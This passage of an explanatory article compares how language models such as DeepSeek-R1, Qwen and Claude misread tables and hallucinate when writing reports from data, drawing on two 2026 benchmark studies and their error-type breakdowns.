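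The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 74.6 for numerical accuracy on single tables but 28.4 on tables with more than 50,000 cells. Some of that drop came from missing data rather than misreading, because the researchers cut off any table too long for the model. The prompt may also have encouraged unsupported claims, since it required at least 1,000 words and instructed the model to change its angle rather than mention "insufficient data".

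Even so, human raters scored expert-written reports much higher than DeepSeek-R1's on a sample of 50 questions. The average scores, which combined numerical accuracy, coverage and general quality, were 96.5 for the experts and 65.6 for DeepSeek-R1.

The researchers also reviewed 50 faulty reports and sorted the errors by type:

| Type of error | Share |
|---|---|
| Caused by a table that had been cut off | 25% |
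| Wrong calculations and other false numbers | 22% |
| Irrelevant content or unsupported conclusions | 20% |
| Missing key points | 17% |
| Misread table structure, such as a wrong column or table | 16% |

In a report meant to cover the first quarter of the year, DeepSeek-R1 gave Shenzhen's sales as ¥4.529 million. That number is in the table, but it is the city's total for January to May. Fine-tuned T5 made the same kind of mistake with the Bulgarian election results. In another report, DeepSeek-R1 took gross sales from the wrong table of two.

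The 16% is a share of the errors found in faulty reports, so it doesn't show how often models take numbers from the wrong column. The 22% classed as false numbers may also include some misplaced numbers. The review does establish that large models without data-to-text fine-tuning still use numbers out of context.

The way a table is converted to text still matters. Qwen2.5 72B averaged 59.6 over the three measures when it received tables in Markdown, which separates cells with vertical bars, and 55.8 when it received the same tables in JSON, which labels each value. Repeating the labels evidently doesn't guarantee a better report, perhaps because it also lengthens the input.

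### When a correct fact counts as a hallucination

In *Hunt Instead of Wait*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) test more recent models on DDR-Bench, which they built from hospital records, company accounts and data from wearable sensors. A model receives a starting point, such as a patient's number, but no question. It explores the database with SQL and Python, decides when to stop and reports what it has found.

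The researchers checked 1,850 findings for hallucinations by comparing each one with everything available to the model when it generated that finding. The table gives results for four of the ten models.

| Model | Company accounts | Wearable sensors | Hospital records | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 4.98% | 1.11% | 6.15% | 4.08% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 0% | 2.86% | 0.95% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.82% | 0% | 0% | 0.61% |
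| Qwen3-Next 80B | 7.95% | 3.85% | 5.26% | 5.69% |

These rates are much lower than the earlier results but not comparable with them, because Liu and colleagues counted a finding as hallucinated only if it contained correct information that could not be derived from the input. They wanted to know whether models were relying on facts memorised in training. In one typical case, a model attributed a change in a company's finances to an acquisition that the data didn't mention. In another, a database query returned only part of a patient's medication list, and the model added other drugs usually prescribed for the diagnosis.

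For the mention-detection table, this definition would cover a text that correctly named the university where Lee et al. worked, but not the claim "our full model reaches 83.7 recall", because it is false. Claude's average of 4.08% may therefore exclude any values it misread from the right table. The study of careless table reading counted such misquotations directly and found higher rates, though with other models.

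The averages are also imprecise. With about 60 sampled findings per model and database, a single hallucination can change a rate by more than a percentage point.

DDR-Bench has a separate accuracy score, the share of facts on a checklist that a model's findings support, which false readings could lower. Claude had the highest average, 47.7%. The researchers examined 206 failures from all the models and attributed 58% to exploring the database too little. Other failures included mistaking a downward trend for an upward one, but the researchers didn't separately count cases where a model used the wrong row or column.

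Among the Qwen2.5 models, a tenfold increase in parameters raised accuracy by less than three percentage points. Liu and colleagues attribute the better results of newer Qwen models mainly to training for reasoning and for acting independently, although comparing generations doesn't isolate the effect of any one change in training.

The newest models tested on DDR-Bench date from late 2025. *From Tables to Quantified Statements* was published in September 2026 but tested models from 2024 and 2025. Both sets of error rates may not hold for models released in the second half of 2026.

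An experiment with Qwen3-Next 80B suggests that choosing what to look up is part of the difficulty. When the researchers turned each fact on the checklist into an explicit question, average accuracy rose from 32.6% to 43.2%. Accuracy rose from 45.6% to 70.6% on company accounts but fell slightly on the sensor data. Fine-tuned T5 showed a similar contrast between answering questions and writing freely.
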